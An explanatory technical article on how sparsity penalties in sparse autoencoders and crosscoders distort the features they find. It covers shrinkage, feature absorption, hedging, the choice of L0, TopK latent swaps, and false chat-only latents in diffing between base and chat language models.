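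Researchers call this underestimate shrinkage. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that shrinkage makes L1 activations a biased measure of feature strength. The bias is proportionally largest for weak features, because the penalty subtracts the same amount from every active latent. If it subtracts 2, a feature of strength 2.5 gets an activation of 0.5, a fifth of its true value, and any feature weaker than 2 gets an activation of zero.

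Shrinkage explains only part of the difference between L1 and TopK SAEs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* held each trained decoder fixed and solved for the activations that best reconstructed the input. Activations rose on average in the L1 SAEs, as the formula predicts, but not in the TopK SAEs. The correction closed only part of the gap in reconstruction, so the two must also differ in their directions or in which latents they activate.

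One fix is to split the encoder into a part that decides which latents fire and a part that estimates how strongly they fire, and to apply the L1 penalty only to the first part (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*).

### Rules that limit how many latents fire

TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU avoid shrinkage by limiting the number of active latents instead of their total activation. BatchTopK applies its limit across a whole batch during training, then switches to one fixed threshold so that an input's latent activations don't depend on the rest of its batch (*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024).

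Training a JumpReLU SAE is awkward because the number of active latents (L0) changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) penalizes L0 directly, using straight-through estimators to substitute an approximate gradient for the missing one.

Suppose four features have directions at right angles, and each latent detects one of them correctly. The rules still give different descriptions of two inputs:

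| Rule | Input A, true strengths 9, 7, 6, 1 | Input B, true strengths 5, 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 with λ = 4 | 7, 5, 4, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 9, 7, 0, 0 | 5, 2, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK with k = 2 | 9, 7, 6, 0 | 5, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with thresholds 4, 4, 0.5, 0.5 | 9, 7, 6, 1 | 5, 0, 1, 0 |

TopK drops the third feature on input A, where its strength is 6, but keeps the second feature on input B, where its strength is only 2. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that TopK in effect sets a separate penalty for activating a latent on each input, while BatchTopK sets one penalty for the whole batch. A TopK SAE will therefore tend to omit features from complicated inputs and fill its quota with weak features on simple inputs.

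### A penalty that improved the usual metrics

In February 2024, Anthropic reported trying to remove shrinkage by changing the shape of the penalty. It replaced the L1 term for an activation $a$ with

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Ba),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants. Near zero this rises with slope $A$, like an L1 penalty, but it levels off for strong activations, so it stops pushing them down. With $A = 4$ and $B = 1$ in the earlier example, the feature of strength 1.5 still reads as 0, but the one of strength 10 now reads as almost exactly 10.

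The new SAEs were better on both L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but they were much harder to interpret. Many more latents fired frequently than under L1, and the most frequent fired on over 10% of inputs. Changing both constants over a wide range didn't fix this. Since even a stronger penalty didn't remove the frequent latents, too little pressure towards zero was probably not the only problem. The team said it had no solid theoretical explanation.

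Tanh was the better of the two penalties on the standard metrics alone. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe uses a tanh penalty again, but with JumpReLU and different starting weights, so the frequent latents probably came from the penalty combined with other parts of the training recipe.

### The shape of concept each rule can isolate

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) analyze how an SAE's activation function limits which inputs can switch a latent on. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent switches on for every input on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. In a TopK SAE, a latent's activation must also be among the k largest for that input, which gives the region of inputs that activate it a more flexible shape. But TopK separates concepts mainly by angle, and it uses the same number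 of latents for every input.

They tested the first limitation on clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. Some clusters were far from the origin, where a straight line could separate them from the rest, and others were closer in. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified an outer cluster perfectly, with an F1 score of 1, but never scored above 0.5 on an inner one. TopK latents did somewhat poorly on both.

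One experiment tested the limitation of a fixed k on five constructed clusters in 128 dimensions, which varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once k exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the more complex clusters and reached 80% on nearly all of them. BatchTopK wasn't in the comparison, but it can also vary the number of latents it uses, so it would probably do better than TopK here.

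Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents fire according to the input's distance from learned points. It identified both the inner and the outer clusters perfectly. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, it also had the most selective latents for all ten image classes they tested.

These tests favor SpaDE in two ways. Its designers built it to handle the two properties that were varied in the artificial data. Each input also belonged to only one concept, whereas the superposition hypothesis assumes that several features are active at once. SpaDE also has geometric limits. As Bhalla and colleagues explain, an ordinary SAE's reconstructions lie in a cone, which has no outer edge, while a method that represents concepts as points can only reconstruct activations inside the region those points enclose. The experiments are good evidence that each rule misses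 some kinds of concept, but they don't show how common those kinds are in language models.

### Absorption leaves gaps in general latents

The word *short* illustrated earlier how an L1 penalty can favor merging a general feature into a more specific latent, which leaves the general latent off. Researchers call this feature absorption, and it lowers L0 as well. Suppose a network represents "starts with L" and "lion" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, both active at strength 1 on the word *lion*. An SAE can describe the word exactly in two ways:

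| Latents active on *lion* | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with L" at 1 and "lion" at 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One merged latent at 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

The merged latent points along the sum of the two directions, which has length $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that an SAE can move from the separate solution to the merged one without ever increasing its loss. Let $f_1$ be the general direction and $f_2$ the specific one. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, give the general latent the encoder vector $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and the decoder direction $f_1$. Give the specific latent the encoder vector $f_2$ and the decoder direction $f_2 + \delta f_1$. On *lion*, the general latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the specific one at 1, and the reconstruction is

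$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. The L1 penalty, with each activation weighted by the length of its decoder direction, is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. Training that starts from the correct latents can therefore end in full absorption.

TopK has no L1 penalty to reduce, but merging two latents frees a place among the k largest for another latent, which can lower the reconstruction error. The same paper found absorption in TopK SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B and in every other language-model SAE it tested.

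The clearest case comes from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it didn't fire on *short*. A latent for the word *short* fired instead. A separately trained linear classifier had located a "starts with S" direction, and the *short* latent was only about a fifth as similar to that direction as the general S latent was. But the *short* latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

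Chanin and colleagues then asked Gemma to name the first letter of *short*. Removing the *short* latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they first subtracted the "starts with S" component from the latent, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that Gemma used the general "starts with S" feature on *short*, even though the latent for that feature was off.

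Absorption can also be partial. In artificial data where the general feature varied in strength, its latent typically fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when the specific feature was also present, and not at all when the general feature was weaker. Absorption can also occur when the specific feature doesn't always imply the general one. When the general feature accompanied the specific one in 95% of cases, the general latent fired at 0.67.

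In the Gemma Scope SAEs, absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts only cases where the general latent is completely off and a single other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. A latent's strongest examples won't reveal the problem, since they all come from inputs where it fires. A deception latent used for monitoring could therefore look accurate on every example a researcher reads and still fail to fire on particular kinds of deception.

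In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues add a loss term that penalizes similar latents for firing together. They report less absorption on three language models at the same reconstruction quality. So absorption also depends on the training loss, and can't be measured by reconstruction quality alone.

### Narrow dictionaries mix correlated features

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but causes a different error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a feature has no latent of its own, latents for related features take on part of its direction.

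We can calculate this for an SAE with one latent and two features at right angles, where the specific feature occurs only with the general one. Suppose the general feature is active alone on a share $p$ of inputs, and both are active on a share $q$, always at strength 1. Let the latent use the same unit vector as encoder and decoder, tilted by an angle $\theta$ from the general direction towards the specific one. The error is $\sin^2\theta$ when the general feature is alone and $1-\sin 2\theta$ when both are active, so the average is

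$$p\sin^2\theta + q\,(1-\sin 2\theta),$$

which is smallest where

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2q}{p}.$$

The best angle is zero only if the features never occur together. With $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.05$, it is about 13 degrees, and the tilt lowers the average error from 0.050 to 0.038. The latent then contains about 0.24 of the specific feature for every unit of the general one. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on features with these frequencies and found a ratio of about a quarter.

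A stronger L1 penalty doesn't fix this case, because tilting the latent toward the missing feature doesn't make it fire on more inputs. Two negatively correlated features cause a similar problem, except that the latent picks up a negative amount of the missing feature. A strong penalty helped only when the features were positively correlated but could each occur alone.

To look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B, they trained an SAE, added 64 latents and continued training. For comparison, they also continued training the original SAE on the same text. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, training should remove that part, changing the old latent along the new latent's direction. In one example, a new latent for CSS files in web pages took its largest component from an old latent for `rel`, an HTML attribute used to link such files.

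The old latents changed more along the new directions than along random ones at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536, and the effect was much larger at 4,096 latents and below. This trend with size is more convincing than the nonzero scores of all the SAEs, because the old and new latents learn from the same activations. Both may therefore favor high-variance directions, which alone could produce more overlap than random directions would.

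Absorption and hedging thus trade off against each other. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but each of their small groups of latents is effectively a narrow dictionary, so it hedges more. Chanin and colleagues got better results on several measures by giving each group's loss about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger group's. They don't expect one set of weights to remove both errors for every feature.

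### A wrong L0 also mixes features

An SAE can have enough latents but be unable to use enough of them on each input. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from five features, with an average of two active per input, and trained BatchTopK SAEs with five latents. With L0 set to 2, the SAE learned the features perfectly. When they set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, the SAE moved away from it. Four latents picked up a component of the fifth feature, positive if the features tended to occur together and negative if they tended not to.

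They repeated the test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features. At 18, the SAE also learned mixtures, but many latents were still correct. The SAE trained at 5 had a squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE that they gave the true directions and the same L0. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training can't avoid the problem.

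This undermines the usual way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and choose the SAE with the lower curve. When L0 is below the true L0, a wrong dictionary scores better than a perfect one.

A sparsity schedule that starts at the wrong L0 can also change which features an SAE learns, even if it ends at the correct one. In the same artificial data, an SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and moved gradually to the correct value of 11 learned the correct features, while one that started at 2 and moved to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end. Starting too sparse is therefore riskier than starting too dense, at least in artificial data. However, the SAE that started at 2 had only 5,000 steps at the correct L0 and might have recovered with more.

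Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, but mixed latents should be detectable, because latents that contain parts of the same features will have more similar decoder directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore averaged the absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions over all pairs of latents. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0.

On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can classify text by known labels, also worked best at an L0 near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so the paper concludes that most are too sparse.

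The evidence on first letters complicates that conclusion. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, single latents that detect a word's first letter were most accurate at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. At lower L0 they missed too many words, and at higher L0 they fired on too many words that start with other letters. The two studies used different kinds of SAE and different tests, so their results don't strictly conflict, but they suggest that the best L0 depends on the concept.

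One of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own SAEs provides similar evidence. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to mix fewer features than at 200, while others seemed to mix more. JumpReLU may work better when latents differ in this way because each latent has its own threshold. In the artificial data, JumpReLU SAEs stayed near the correct L0 across a wide range of penalty strengths, and on Gemma they outperformed BatchTopK in sparse probing when L0 was high.

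### Larger dictionaries split features and recombine them

As a dictionary grows, it gains features and also changes the ones it had. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of eight sizes, from 768 to 98,304 latents, on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error.

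Some latents lowered the error when added, so they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Most of these had a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE. By that threshold, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were new. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE reconstructed activations much worse than usual where it fired.

Other latents raised the error when added, because the smaller SAE already represented the same information. They worked only as replacements for existing latents. Sometimes one general latent had split into several specific ones. For example, one Gemma Scope SAE has separate latents for tokens starting with a lowercase and an uppercase L. This splitting does little harm if a researcher notices it, since the two latents together still cover the letter.

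Some latents in the larger SAE each resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined them. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes independently. Six latents can describe any colored shape, with two active at a time. Nine latents can give each combination its own latent, such as "blue square". As with *lion*, this cuts L0 from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41, even though neither feature implies the other. With ten colors and ten shapes, the combined version needs 100 latents instead of 20, so only a large dictionary has room for it.

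To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to represent each direction. It represented the direction for Albert Einstein with latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts that made up a latent, GPT-4o-mini picked that latent out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

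The parts resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so larger dictionaries seem to contain combinations of what smaller ones learn. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. The remaining 45% may include something specific to Einstein that the network represents separately. Being able to interpret the parts also doesn't mean that the network builds the concept from them, because related concepts could have similar directions for other reasons.

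Sparsity may also explain some of the combinations. All eight SAEs had an L0 between 35 and 44. If that is too low for GPT-2, the SAEs would mix features at any dictionary size. Training a large SAE at a higher L0 and breaking down its directions in the same way would help separate the effect of sparsity from that of dictionary size.

### Small changes can swap TopK latents

The sparsity rule also affects what researchers conclude about how features influence each other. To find out what a latent does, they often set it to zero and check which latents change in the next layer. In a TopK SAE, a tiny change can replace one active latent with another.

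Suppose k = 2 and three latents in the next layer have values of 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0 before the selection. The SAE keeps the first two. If zeroing an earlier latent raises the third value by 0.2, the SAE's activations change as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TopK with k = 2 | 5.0, 3.1, 0 | 5.0, 0, 3.2 |
| ReLU | 5.0, 3.1, 3.0 | 5.0, 3.1, 3.2 |

Li defines a latent's margin as the distance its value must move before the selection changes. Here the third latent is 0.1 below the cutoff, so the change of 0.2 exceeds its margin. One TopK activation therefore rises by 3.2 and another falls by 3.1, while the ReLU activation changes by 0.2.

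Li tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs for neighboring layers of small Pythia models and found that zeroing one latent changed which latents the next SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. For a ReLU pair, some latent switched on or off in 69% of cases, but such latents accounted for 5% of the squared change. When a ReLU latent switches on, its activation rises from zero without a jump.

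Attribution graphs miss these swaps because they estimate each effect from derivatives taken before the intervention, with the set of selected latents held fixed. In the example, the third latent starts out unselected, so the graph would predict no change. On the main Pythia-70M pair, the graph's typical error was 0.739 times the size of the true change, compared with 1 for predicting no change. When Li applied the graph's predicted changes to all the values and selected the top k again, the error fell to 0.121.

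The sparsity rule seems to cause most of this error. One TopK pair and the ReLU pair came from the same network and layers, but their errors were 0.794 and 0.075, respectively. The graphs also worked well for small interventions. When Li weakened a latent by 10% instead of removing it, the error was at most 0.02 on every pair.

An attribution graph between TopK SAEs can therefore be accurate about small changes but wrong about which latents turn on after a removal. JumpReLU latents also jump when they cross their thresholds, so they probably have the same problem, but Li didn't measure them.

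But the swaps needn't reflect large changes in the network. The latents that entered and left typically added up to a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the network's own activation, and a change in the SAE's reconstruction error canceled the excess. Li then tested how well the predicted latents forecast Pythia's choice between singular and plural verbs, leaving the reconstruction error as it was before the intervention. The ordinary graph's forecasts had an average error of 0.146. Forecasts from the more accurate prediction of the latents had an error of 0.285, which was worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change.

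Selecting again therefore described the SAE more accurately but the network less accurately. Much of the swapping appears to come from the SAE rather than the network, at least for this task and this pair of layers. Before reporting that removing one feature switches on another, researchers should check that the network's activation moves in the new latent's direction by a similar amount.

The cutoff also makes graphs from different seeds look less alike. Li rewrote the latents of one SAE as combinations of another's. This reproduced 85% of the first SAE's graph among its active latents, measured by squared size. The figure fell to 47% when the second graph could include only its own active latents. Adding back the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss. Many of the missing connections were in the second SAE, on latents that had just missed the cutoff.

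### Matching the settings to the data

On the artificial data, an SAE with the right size and L0 learned the true features exactly, even when they were correlated. This supports the view that these errors come from poor settings and that some settings fit a network better than others. Hindupur and colleagues likewise recommend choosing an SAE to suit the geometry of the data. However, a good match is hard to recognize without knowing the true features.

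Reconstruction error can't identify the correct dictionary, because an incorrect one reconstructs better when L0 is too low. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial benchmark, Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best despite their poor explained variance.

To choose L0, a researcher can train SAEs at several values and find the point below which the decoder directions quickly become more similar to one another. This needs no labels, which makes it useful for networks trained on biological or chemical data. But this similarity can stay nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so the method is better at ruling out values that are far too low than at finding the best one. To check the dictionary size, the researcher can add latents and continue training. If the old latents lose parts of their directions to the new ones, the dictionary was probably too small for those features.

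With labeled examples, researchers can test a single concept more directly. They can train a linear classifier to detect the concept from the network's activations, then look for examples where the classifier correctly detects it but the concept's latent is off. Removing the latents that do fire on those examples shows whether one of them has absorbed the concept. A different sparsity setting or dictionary size suits the concept better if its latent then fires on the missed examples without also firing on more examples that lack the concept.

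No single setting is likely to suit every concept, because the best L0 differed between tests and narrow and wide dictionaries produce opposite errors. Leask and colleagues therefore advise trying several sizes and choosing one for the task. This is sensible for building a classifier, but it weakens any claim about the network, because someone who adjusts an SAE until it has a clean latent for a concept has partly selected for that result. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing the settings with one group of labeled concepts and testing the SAE on another.

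## Did fine-tuning create a concept, or did the crosscoder's loss?

In the best-studied case, most of the concepts that fine-tuning seemed to have created were artifacts of the crosscoder's loss. A crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty on the base and chat versions of the language model Gemma 2 2B had 3,176 latents that looked unique to the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that about two thirds of them were also clearly present in the base model (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025). A smaller set really was unique to the chat model and helps to explain how it behaves.

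### Reading a difference from two decoder directions

Developers first train a base model to predict text and then fine-tune it, for example into a chat model that answers questions and refuses some requests. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the first stage, so researchers hope that listing what it changed is easier than understanding the whole model. Comparing the two models to find these changes is called model diffing.

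A crosscoder is an SAE for two networks at once. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder receives one activation vector from each. A latent has a single activation $f_j$, computed from both vectors, but two decoder directions:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = c^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = c^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

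A concept that matters in both models needs two directions of substantial length. If it exists only in the chat model, the base direction has nothing to reconstruct and should shrink to zero. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced crosscoders in 2024, therefore compared the two lengths, using the score

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\!\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right).$$

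The score is 1 if the base direction has length zero, 0.5 if the lengths are equal, and 0 if the chat direction has length zero. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if it scores at least 0.9, so its base direction can be up to a fifth as long as its chat direction. The scores fell into three distinct groups (base-only, shared and chat-only), which made the division look natural. Lindsey and colleagues took the chat-only latents to be concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

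A concept that the base model lacks should produce a base direction near zero, but the L1 penalty can also produce one in two other ways. We therefore can't conclude from the lengths alone that fine-tuning created the concept.

### Complete shrinkage

The penalty on one latent is $\lambda f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$, so each direction adds its own length to the cost. Suppose a concept has strength 10 in the chat model and 1.5 in the base model, and $\lambda = 4$. Let $s$ be the strength that the latent contributes to a reconstruction, meaning its activation times the length of the direction. The loss is

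$$(10 - s_{\text{chat}})^2 + (1.5 - s_{\text{base}})^2 + 4\,(s_{\text{chat}} + s_{\text{base}}).$$

The terms for the two models don't interact, so each strength shrinks by up to 2, as it would for a single latent. This leaves 8 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The latent therefore scores 1, as it would if the base model lacked the concept. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The concept is still in the base model's activation, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

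In this example the concept is much weaker in the base model, and even the correct lengths would score 0.93. The distortion is worse for a concept with strength 3.5 in the chat model and 1.5 in the base model. The fitted strengths are 1.5 and 0, so the score is again 1 and the latent counts as chat-only. The true strengths would give 0.79, which is too low to count as chat-only.

The error depends on adding the two lengths separately. An ordinary SAE trained on the two activation vectors joined end to end would penalize the length of the joined direction, $\sqrt{\|d^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$. This shrinks both strengths in the same proportion:

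| True strengths (chat, base) | Fitted with summed lengths | Score | Fitted with joint length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1.5 | 8, 0 | 1 | 8.02, 1.20 | 0.93 |
| 3.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 0 | 1 | 1.66, 0.71 | 0.79 |

### Latent decoupling

The second error can occur even if the concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose its strength is 1 in each. The crosscoder can use one shared latent with two directions of length 1, or it can use two latents, one with only a base direction and one with only a chat direction. Both options reconstruct the activations exactly, and the summed penalty doesn't distinguish between them:

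| Description of the concept | Summed lengths | Joint length | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Two separate latents | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If training ends at the second solution, the crosscoder shows one concept unique to each model, even though both models share a single concept. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling. More generally, several base latents together can reconstruct the missing base direction. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, so it favors the single shared latent, which leaves room for another latent to be active.

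The incentive to decouple is stronger when the two models use the same concept on partly different text. An accurate description then needs three latents, one for text where both models use the concept and one for each model's separate uses. With a summed L1 penalty, two latents that each cover all of one model's uses achieve the same loss, and the third can represent something else. Under BatchTopK, the two-latent version uses two of the limited number of active latents, instead of one, on every text where both models use the concept.

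The L1 crosscoder trained on Gemma provides direct evidence of decoupling. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in it, each made up of a chat-only latent and a base-only latent whose directions had a similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly on different text, while in others their activity overlapped substantially. These pairs include at most 3.4% of the 3,176 chat-only latents, so if decoupling is common, it must usually involve looser matches or combinations of latents.

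### Changing only the shape of the penalty

Delisle and Tan, who traced unstable SAE latents to one dominant direction in the activations, also compared two forms of the penalty, one using the summed length and the other the joint length. They trained ReLU crosscoders with each penalty on pairs of activation sets from the language model Pythia-1.4B. They counted a latent as exclusive if one of its directions was less than a ninth as long as the other.

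With the joint length they found no exclusive latents at any of three penalty strengths, and TopK crosscoders had none either. With the summed lengths, the number depended heavily on $\lambda$:

| Activations compared | λ | L0 | Exclusive latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 12 and 16 | 0.001 | 2,708 | 28.0% |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 0.003 | 620 | 7.2% |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 0.01 | 63 | 1.1% |
| Training step 71,000 and the final model | 0.001 | 2,433 | 14.1% |
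| Training step 71,000 and the final model | 0.003 | 756 | 0.2% |
| Training step 71,000 and the final model | 0.01 | 73 | 0.1% |

This is good evidence that the summed penalty produces exclusive latents, because the network and text stayed the same. But the shrinkage calculation alone predicts that a stronger penalty would create more of them, and here it created fewer. A strong penalty may remove weak latents before they can become one-sided. Finding no exclusive latents isn't necessarily right either, since different layers and training stages could well have real differences. The table also uses only one seed, and neither comparison is between a base model and its chat version.

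In the same experiments, the summed penalty produced no exclusive latents when both inputs were copies of the same activations, even though it was no higher for separate latents than for a shared one. Decoupling probably needs a real difference between the models to start, such as a concept that one of them uses more widely.

### Latent scaling

To check a chat-only latent, Minder and colleagues ignored its base direction and measured how much its chat direction helps to explain the base model's activations. This test, latent scaling, finds the multiple of the latent's contribution that best fits them:

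$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\| \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \right\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{chat}}\!\cdot h^{\text{base}}(x_i)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

Suppose the chat direction has length 1, the latent's activation is either 0 or 1, and the base activation contains the concept at strength $\alpha$ or not at all. Then $\beta_j^{\text{base}}$ is $\alpha$ times the fraction of the latent's active inputs on which the base activation contains the concept. If $\alpha$ is 1 and that fraction is 0.6, $\beta_j^{\text{base}}$ is also 0.6.

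The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the test uses the ratio

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}.$$

A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. A real chat concept can score somewhat above 0 because features in superposition overlap, so its direction will pick up a little of other features.

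Two variants of the ratio show why a latent falsely appears to be chat-only. The error ratio replaces the full activations with what the crosscoder's other latents fail to reconstruct, so it is high after complete shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstructions instead, so it is high after decoupling, when other latents reconstruct the concept in the base model.

Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. In the shrinkage examples, the concept with strengths 10 and 1.5 has an error ratio of 0.15 and passes, while the one with strengths 3.5 and 1.5 has an error ratio of 0.43 and fails. The decoupled concept also fails, because its reconstruction ratio is 1. A concept can therefore count as chat-specific even if it is weakly present in the base model, and the exact cutoffs are a matter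 of judgment.

### Results on five pairs of models

The main experiment compared an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per input, and trained on a mixture of web text and chats. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two Llama chat models, a medical model fine-tuned from Gemma's chat version, and a small reasoning model that had undergone further reinforcement learning. This table counts a latent as false if its ratio was above 0.6:

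| Fine-tuned model | Looked new, L1 | Of these, false | Looked new, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Medical Gemma 2 2B | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning Qwen 1.5B | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The pattern holds across model families and kinds of fine-tuning. In the last two rows, however, BatchTopK made no false reports because it marked no latents as new, which would be correct only if the training had added nothing new.

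The norm score also misses some latents in BatchTopK crosscoders that look specific to the chat model. On Gemma, 301 BatchTopK latents passed the stricter test, with ratios below 0.2. Only 134 latents had a norm score of at least 0.9, the cutoff for chat-only, so the norm score missed at least 167 of the 301. The L1 crosscoder had only 13 latents with ratios below 0.2, and 201 below 0.4.

The two crosscoders differed in more than their sparsity rule. The BatchTopK crosscoder also used an auxiliary loss for dead latents, and its weight vectors started at length 1 instead of 0.05, so the penalty may account for only part of the gap. The penalty is still the most likely main cause, because in the Pythia experiments its shape alone determined whether exclusive latents appeared.

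Minder and colleagues also examined an L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently on the same Gemma models and layer. It was much smaller, with 16,384 latents, of which just 265 were chat-only. These chat-only latents showed signs of both errors, with even higher error ratios, so the problem isn't limited to one group's training code.

### Do the latents account for the chat model's behavior?

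Latent scaling tests whether the base model's activations contain a direction, but not whether the direction affects what the chat model writes. To test this, Minder and colleagues tried to turn base activations into chat activations. They added what a chosen set of latents contributes to the chat reconstruction to the base model's activation, then ran the remaining layers of the chat model on the result. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions match, to measure how far the resulting next-word predictions were from the chat model's normal ones.

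The test puts false chat-only latents at a disadvantage. If the base activation already contains a latent's concept, adding it again counts it twice, which shouldn't bring the predictions closer to the chat model's.

They took the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest norm scores, and split each group in half by score. Over nine tokens near the start of each response, the higher-scoring half of the BatchTopK latents reduced the divergence by 50%, compared with 6% for the lower-scoring half. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half. A norm near zero was therefore informative only in the BatchTopK crosscoder, although both crosscoders were trained on the same two models.

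But the L1 crosscoder had found some important chat concepts. When Minder and colleagues ranked the same L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the best half reduced the divergence almost as much as the best BatchTopK half over those early tokens. With all latents included, both crosscoders reduced it by 78% early in the response and by 59% over the full response, so they captured about the same amount of what fine-tuning had changed. The L1 penalty mainly made the norm score useless for identifying the latents that captured the change.

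Many of the BatchTopK latents also make sense as chat concepts. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences and feelings, with an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" Others respond to a user's false statement or to particular reasons for refusing a request. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents that failed the scaling test worst were also clearly harder to interpret.

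These latents capture only part of the difference between the models. Over full responses, adding the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct worked slightly better than adding all its latents. About 40% of the BatchTopK chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Replacing the base activations with chat activations at just those tokens worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the best half of the latents. A latent's effect may therefore come partly from where it fires.

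### Reserving latents for each model

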